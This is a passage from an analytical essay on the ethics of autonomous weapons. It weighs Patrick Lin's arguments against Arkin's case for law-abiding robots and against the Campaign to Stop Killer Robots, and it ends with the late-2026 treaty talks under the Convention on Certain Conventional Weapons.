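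That warning is a good reply to Docherty's point about compassion, since poison also lacks compassion and nobody gives that as the reason for banning it. But it doesn't answer Asaro, who blames the people who delegate the decision. Asaro acknowledges that a ban on his grounds would be new in arms control. Earlier treaties dealt with what a weapon does to people or its inability to spare civilians, while his would deal with how someone decides to use it. An autonomous weapon may fire ordinary bullets, so if it is evil in itself, it is evil for a different reason than poison is.

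### Too accurate, or needlessly lethal?

Lin then offered the critics two arguments of his own. First, he suggested that autonomous weapons might be evil because they are too accurate. A robot that hits exactly where it aims could kill nearly everyone it shoots.

He based this on the SIrUS Project, a Red Cross study named after the legal ban on "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". Coupland, who edited the study, explains that experts used military data and hospital records of 26,636 war-wounded people to establish the effects of ordinary weapons, then proposed four criteria for recognising weapons with worse effects. Under one of them, a weapon fails if more than 25% of the people it hits die before they reach medical care, or more than 5% of those who reach hospital die there. In the hospital records, among patients who arrived within a day, 4.6% of those with bullet wounds and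 4.0% of those with fragment wounds died. A weapon that hit 100 soldiers and only just passed would kill 25 of them in the field and about four of the other 75 in hospital.

Lin overstated the authority of these limits. In his CIA briefing, reposted in Low's *Not Just the Skies, Robots Are Taking Over the Battlefield* (2011), he called them a Red Cross rule that bans such weapons. In Geneva he called them "previously established" guidelines. The limits were only a proposal, which the United States and other governments resisted and the Red Cross let lapse after a meeting of experts in 2001.

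The criteria also cover only the effects of a weapon's design. If a sniper aims at people's heads, more of them die, but Coupland attributes this to how the sniper uses the rifle. Lin's argument about accuracy may still apply to autonomous weapons, because their aiming software is part of their design. A robot built to shoot people in the head might therefore fail a test that the sniper's rifle passes. It would also come close to breaking a much older principle, that no weapon should make death inevitable. But its makers could solve the problem by changing where it aims, and the same objection would apply to a remote-controlled gun with the same aiming software.

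In the 2011 briefing, Lin added that such a robot would threaten the idea of a fair fight. This is weak support, because armies are allowed to use aircraft and artillery against enemies who have neither.

He also suggested that autonomous weapons need not kill at all. A soldier may have to kill to save his own life, but a robot doesn't have that reason. If wounding an enemy is enough, killing him may be superfluous. Heyns gives the example of a frightened soldier who can't tell whether a stranger is a combatant. The soldier may shoot at once, while a robot could move closer and fire only if the stranger fired first.

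That is a good reason for robots to be cautious, but a less convincing one for them to shoot to wound, because a wounded soldier can keep shooting at the people the robot is there to protect. Capturing him would be better, but in 2014 Human Rights Watch thought that robots able to take prisoners were a remote prospect. The argument also has little to do with autonomy, since a drone pilot in Nevada is in no danger either. An autonomous weapon that only wounded people would fully satisfy Lin's argument.

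### Surveys of the public conscience

Surveys are one way to find out what the public conscience requires. Lin thought them useful but not decisive, because the public may be uninformed or may support racist and sexist policies. He said that relying only on surveys in ethics repeats the mistake of relying only on numbers.

Asaro wrote in 2012 that "the vast majority of people" oppose autonomy in lethal systems. The following year, the political scientist Charli Carpenter polled 1,000 Americans and found that only 55% were opposed. When the polling company Ipsos surveyed people in 26 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in December 2018, 61% opposed the use of such weapons and 22% were in favour. Two-thirds of the opponents gave something like the dignity argument, saying that the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, and 54% said that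 the weapons would be unaccountable.

It is less clear how firmly people hold these views. In two experiments on Americans, published in 2016, the political scientist Michael Horowitz varied what participants heard about the weapons before asking their opinion. They were more willing to support developing the weapons when told that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to support using them when told that this would protect American troops. Some of that may be reasonable, since protecting soldiers matters morally. But if killing by machine were wrong in the way that poisoning is, it should not become acceptable because the machine is on one's own side.

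## Does Lin side with Arkin or with the campaign for a ban?

In 2008 Lin was much closer to Arkin. He and his co-authors adopted Arkin's goal of robots that behave better than soldiers, though they doubted that engineers were close to building them. By 2015 he took the arguments for a ban seriously, but he did not endorse one.

### Arkin's case

Arkin points out that soldiers get frightened, tired and angry, and that some take revenge on prisoners or civilians for the deaths of friends. A robot has none of these feelings. Arkin thinks engineers could program one with the laws of war, and that it would then commit fewer crimes than the soldiers it replaced. In a line from his 2009 book, which the philosopher Linda Eggert (2022) quotes in *Handle With Care*, he requires that autonomous weapons be "constrained to adhere to the same laws as humans" or stay off the battlefield. Arkin and a supporter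 of a ban could therefore agree to keep out any robot that can't follow the law, but they disagree about whether to rule out in advance robots that could.

Arkin also thinks that robots could take risks for civilians that soldiers won't. The laws of war rely on the doctrine of double effect, under which soldiers may launch an attack they expect to kill civilians, provided they don't intend those deaths and the military gain is worth them. The political philosopher Michael Walzer added that soldiers must also try to reduce the danger to civilians, even if it increases the danger to themselves, for example by moving closer to a target to be sure of hitting it. According to Lin and colleagues, Arkin adopted Walzer's version for his robots. Few soldiers will readily risk their lives for strangers on the enemy's side, but a robot has no life to protect, so it can move closer and hold its fire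 for longer.

### What the 2008 report takes from him

Following Arkin, Lin and colleagues ask that robots act more ethically than human soldiers, rather than perfectly, particularly by committing fewer war crimes. They think this is probably "a low standard to satisfy".

Their evidence that the standard is low comes from a US Army survey of troops in Iraq, which Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009) cite in *Robots in War*, a paper based on the same Navy-funded research. About 10% of soldiers and marines said they had mistreated a civilian when it wasn't necessary. Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade's life, and fewer than half would report a comrade for unethical behaviour.

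These figures are bad, but they are mostly about cruelty, and robots are more likely to go wrong by making mistakes. A robot that never tortured anyone or took revenge would commit fewer crimes than a soldier, but it might still kill more civilians because it couldn't tell who they were. The chapter on risk partly covers this by also comparing robots' mistakes with those of a typical soldier. An army would have to compare both crimes and mistakes for the standard to protect anyone.

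If robots pass, Lin and colleagues think armies may have a duty to use them. Their example is the Predator, whose operator must have the target in view before firing. The shot comes some time after the operator's command, and the link to the aircraft can fail. A robot close to the target that made its own decisions would, they argue, eventually do as well as the operator or better. At that point, they wrote, the rules for conduct in war "would permit or even demand" such robots, and armies could drop the requirement that a human see the target. They end the chapter by predicting that once such robots exist and have trained in simulations, "there will be little moral justification to keep them sidelined".

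That is close to Arkin's position. If the robot does kill fewer civilians, an army that insists on a human operator is accepting deaths it could have avoided, and it needs a reason. The critics' reason is usually human dignity, which Lin and his co-authors barely discussed in 2008. They asked whether robots that make ethical decisions might affront dignity, and replied that "without more detail" such worries look like a slippery-slope fallacy. Seven years later, Lin spent most of his speaking time in Geneva on the same worry. He still wanted more detail, but he no longer called it a fallacy.

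### Would robots make war easier to start?

Asaro, Sparrow and Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, had objected that robots would make leaders more willing to go to war, because a government loses less political support for fighting when fewer of its own soldiers die. Lin and colleagues give three replies.

They point out that a war is just only if it meets certain conditions, such as self-defence and last resort, and that using robots doesn't change whether it meets them. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection from Sparrow and the others, who worry that leaders will ignore those conditions more often when they have less to lose by doing so.

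The second reply is better. Body armour, long-range missiles and battlefield medicine also reduce a country's own losses. If that were a reason to reject robots, armies should also give up these things and go back to bayonets, a conclusion the authors call ridiculous. A critic could answer that armour saves some soldiers while a robot army might lose almost none, and that leaders may behave differently when they expect almost no losses. The authors themselves find "something sensible" in the idea that war must be terrible to deter people from starting it.

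Their third reply is that an overwhelmingly strong robot force might deter everyone else from fighting, as they think nuclear weapons have done so far, though they admit it might only set off an arms race. Later in the report they predict that other countries will copy the robots and that weaker enemies will turn to more desperate methods, perhaps including biological weapons. If so, robots won't make war less risky for long, but a government might start a war before realising this.

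The authors also considered slowing or halting research until someone had dealt with the worst risks. They decided that most of the problems were not "imminent enough to warrant a research moratorium or delay", and that ethicists could study them while engineers kept working. A country that stopped alone would mainly put itself at a disadvantage. They added that caution conflicts with the outlook of engineers and military planners, which is no doubt true but isn't an argument against caution.

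Lin and his co-authors allowed that they might one day have to consider a halt seriously, but they thought that day was far off. After the drone strike on Zaporizhzhia, it is hard to call the problems distant. Their argument against one country stopping alone still holds, but it doesn't count against a treaty that binds every country. Lin and his co-authors also expected that controlling the spread of robots would probably require new treaties.

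### Where the report holds back

Lin and colleagues were much less confident than Arkin that engineers could build such a robot soon. They thought distinction was the main obstacle. In one of their examples, a robot enters a building known to shelter terrorists, and a girl chasing a ball runs towards it. They weren't sure the robot would hold its fire. A soldier full of adrenaline might shoot her too, and they thought a robot might be less likely to because it can't panic. But that helps only if the robot can recognise a child with a ball. With another second to look, a panicked soldier could usually have seen that she was a child, but a robot with poor recognition software might still get it wrong after a minute.

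Proportionality is hard to program because the law gives no figure for acceptable civilian deaths. Engineers could pick one, such as half the expected deaths among combatants, but they would then be making a decision the law has so far left to commanders.

Lin and colleagues call a long period of rigorous testing a "moral minimum" but explain why it will miss things. A test range is simpler than a battlefield, and a robot's software may have millions of lines of code. In the 2009 paper they add that large teams write such programs and no member knows the whole program, so nobody can be certain what a given command will do. They mention the armed TALON SWORDS robots, which the US Army grounded in Iraq in April 2008. According to early reports, the robots had pointed their guns at friendly soldiers without an order. According to later reports, this hadn't happened, but the robots had malfunctioned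 during development.

All this makes the human standard harder to apply than it sounds. Tests can show that a robot makes fewer mistakes than soldiers in test conditions, but an army needs to know whether it will do so in a city its engineers have never seen, against an enemy trying to fool it.

Until robots are reliable, Lin and colleagues suggest some limits on their use:

- Armies could confine robots to "kill boxes", areas of heavy fighting from which civilians have presumably fled. The same idea would allow armed sentries at a marked perimeter, with safeguards against, say, a child wandering in.
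- Robots could attack only weapons and other machines. John Canning of the US Naval Surface Warfare Center proposed this, so that a fighter who refused to put his rifle down would be in danger only because he was holding it.
- Robots could carry non-lethal or less-lethal weapons at first.

Kill boxes depend on the presumption that civilians have left, but the old and the sick often can't. Lin and his co-authors accept that Canning's idea postpones the problem of distinction without solving it, since a robot may mistake an ice-cream cone for a gun or hit the person holding it. The Zaporizhzhia strike shows another weakness, because the drones were looking for fuel containers but killed people nearby. Less-lethal weapons look like the safest of the three, since a mistake is less likely to kill anyone.

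Lin and his colleagues disagreed with Arkin, or were at least undecided, about whether robots should defend themselves. Arkin wanted robots that could hold their fire because they had no instinct for self-preservation. Lin and his colleagues asked whether that was practical for a machine costing between $100,000 and several million dollars, which a civilian might smash or an enemy might capture and reprogram. Yet in their conclusions they listed robots without self-defence among the promising safeguards. They recognised that a robot can't fully protect itself and also always hold its fire. A robot that shoots to protect itself has to decide quickly who is a threat, as a frightened soldier does, and so loses much of the advantage Arkin claimed for it. The problem is smaller for cheap drones that blow themselves up when they strike.

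### Is obeying the law enough?

Eggert argues that even a robot that never broke the laws of war might kill wrongly "on a massive scale". The law gives soldiers on both sides the same permission to kill, whatever they are fighting for. A Russian soldier in Ukraine may lawfully kill Ukrainian soldiers, and even civilians if their deaths are unintended and not excessive compared with the military gain. She thinks this is morally absurd, because no harm is proportionate to an unjust goal.

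Eggert accepts that the law has good reasons to let soldiers kill people who have done nothing to deserve it. Soldiers often can't tell whether their war is just, and some fight because their government has deceived or coerced them, so it would be unfair to forbid them to defend their lives. But a robot has no life to defend, and nobody can deceive or coerce it in a way that would excuse it, so these reasons don't extend to robots. Eggert would ask whether a robot can spare everyone who has a moral right not to be harmed, and she suggests starting from human rights. She takes no position on a ban.

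One reply is that the robot is a tool, as Lin and his colleagues hold, so the excuses that matter are those of the person who launches it. An officer may be mistaken about the justice of his war whether he fires a shell or sends a robot. Eggert considers this reply but finds it insufficient, because a law that suits human fighters may not suit machines. She is probably right about self-defence, because an officer launching drones from a bunker is seldom saving his own life. But her standard would be hard to apply, because it requires robots that would not fight for an aggressor, and no aggressor would build them.

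Her argument is a bigger problem for anyone who thinks the law settles the matter than for the 2008 report. In that report, Lin and his colleagues called obedience to the laws of war an "acceptable proxy" until engineers could program something closer to morality. But they also said those laws might require the use of robots, and rules that only stand in for morality are a weak basis for such a duty.

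Another problem with the human standard is that it compares one robot with one soldier. The authors describe robots as a way for an army to do the work of many soldiers. Suppose a robot harms half as many civilians per attack as soldiers do, but the army has enough robots to attack three times as often. The army will then harm one and a half times as many civilians as before, even though every robot does better than the human standard.

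### The campaign for a ban, and the "yuck factor"

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wants to prevent this situation from arising. Its supporters fear for international security and doubt that machines can follow the laws of war. Many also think that machines should not decide whom to kill even if they could follow those laws. The Campaign's *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), which called on states to begin treaty negotiations, notes that armies are already deploying the weapons, for example in Ukraine. It also refers to reports of serious harm to civilians from American military AI in Iran and Israeli military AI in Gaza. Those cases are weaker evidence for a ban on autonomous weapons, because the Campaign cites them as examples of military AI in general, which includes systems that only advise people.

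Lin told delegates in 2015 that arguments from dignity and the Martens Clause had to be more precise before they could support a ban. Otherwise, he said, they amounted to a "yuck factor", a vague aversion without much reasoning behind it. People once felt that way about organ transplants and blood transfusions. He argued that all weapons are terrible, so a ban has to rest on what makes one worse than the others. Anti-personnel mines can't distinguish a soldier from a child, and they kill or maim many children. Nuclear weapons are also indiscriminate, and they kill in horrific ways. He asked whether anyone could state the inhumanity of autonomous weapons as clearly.

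Lin's demand for reasons is fair, and some of the Campaign's allies still speak too loosely to meet it. Moffett quotes a warning from the United Nations and the Red Cross that the autonomous targeting of humans brings the world "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", but the warning doesn't explain why such targeting is wrong. Critics such as Asaro do have a statement as short as the one about mines: nobody decided that this person should die. Lin may reject it, but it is more than a feeling of disgust. A clear statement of why a weapon is inhumane also hasn't always led states to ban it. In 2015 no treaty banned nuclear weapons outright, although everyone could say what was wrong with them.

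Lin also warned that the critics' principles might apply more widely than the critics intended. Cyberweapons often attack on their own and spread indiscriminately, and nobody can call them back, so they are more clearly outside human control than robots are. Driverless cars may have to choose between hitting one person and hitting five, and on some accounts a car that makes such a choice violates the right to life and human dignity.

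A critic can accept the point about cyberweapons. If a program that shuts down a hospital's power kills patients, and nobody could have stopped it, the objection to autonomous weapons probably should apply to it too. Cars are a harder case, mostly because of Lin's own example of the hijacked airliner. The German court objected to sacrificing innocent people to save a larger number. A car programmed to hit one pedestrian instead of five seems to do that, while an autonomous weapon aimed at enemy soldiers does not. Someone who opposes the weapons because they delegate a decision to use force does not have to object to cars, since a car in an unavoidable crash isn't attacking anyone.

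He also worried about banning a technology with civilian uses and even humanitarian uses in war. Whether a ban would block those uses depends on how states word the treaty. The ban on chemical weapons still allows people to clean drinking water with chlorine, and a treaty on autonomous weapons could forbid attacks without a human decision while still allowing navigation software.

Near the end of his remarks Lin conceded that fears of a dystopian future "could be a legitimate reason for a ban" if people could state and defend them well enough. He didn't name the fears, but the 2008 report had listed several, including arms races, hacked robots and easier wars. He and his colleagues thought then that most of these called for more research. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, Schwarz wants people to ask whether present work is leading to a more violent future. Arguing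 for a ban from such fears may work better than arguing from dignity, because it doesn't require agreement about what dignity is. But it does require evidence about how armies and governments will behave, which is difficult to get before they have the weapons.

### The risk of co-opting ethicists

Noel Sharkey had warned that a defence ministry could cite the ethicists studying its robots as a reason to go ahead, without any plan to deal with the risks they found. Lin and colleagues listed this problem in their own report, which the US Navy funded. They replied that people would notice if a ministry ignored its experts, and that its spending on robot ethics would show how committed it was. They admitted that by then it could be too late for anyone already harmed.

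Neither reply is convincing. A ministry that wanted cover would willingly pay for it, so the level of funding doesn't show which of the two motives a ministry has. The authors also say in their conclusions that much military robotics work is probably secret, which makes it hard to know whose advice a ministry has followed.

The funding doesn't make the report's arguments wrong, but it is more likely to have influenced which questions the authors took up. They spent most of the report on how to introduce robots responsibly, and said that whether armies may deploy them at all needed fuller discussion. They also hoped to stop "irrational public fears" from derailing research. In Geneva, where he spoke only for himself, Lin was more open to the critics.

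### Lin's position since 2015

The publications list of Lin's research group at Cal Poly, which runs to August 2024, includes several later pieces on the subject, such as *When It Comes to AI and Weapons, the Tech World Needs Philosophers* (The Washington Post, 2018) and a 2020 paper on autonomous weapons and the moral equality of combatants. The list gives no authors for either and includes work by Lin's colleagues, so it isn't evidence of his own views.

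Lin's last known position on a ban dates from April 2015, when he neither endorsed one nor ruled it out. No known statement by him from 2025 or 2026 changes this, though he may have changed his mind.

### The treaty talks at the end of 2026

States have meanwhile kept negotiating without agreeing on the philosophy. According to a United Nations transcript, an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years of work. Løvold describes that report as heavily watered down. Halfway through the review conference in November, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

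The convention works by consensus, so the majority kept making concessions to Russia and the United States. Løvold reports that the draft still contained the words "prohibitions and restrictions" at about two o'clock on the last night, but no longer did by half past three. The outcome was two more years of talks on an instrument that may not be binding. Human Rights Watch called the result "disappointing", according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (2026), which wanted binding rules, regretted that states had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

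Clearer principles of the kind Lin asked for would probably not have changed this result. Most states were already willing to negotiate. The opposition came from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes, and they have an interest in keeping their options open. Løvold concludes that states serious about rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. States did this with anti-personnel mines, Lin's own example of a weapon whose inhumanity people can explain. They could not agree on a mine ban under the same convention, so those that wanted one wrote a separate treaty in 1997, which neither Russia nor the United States has joined.
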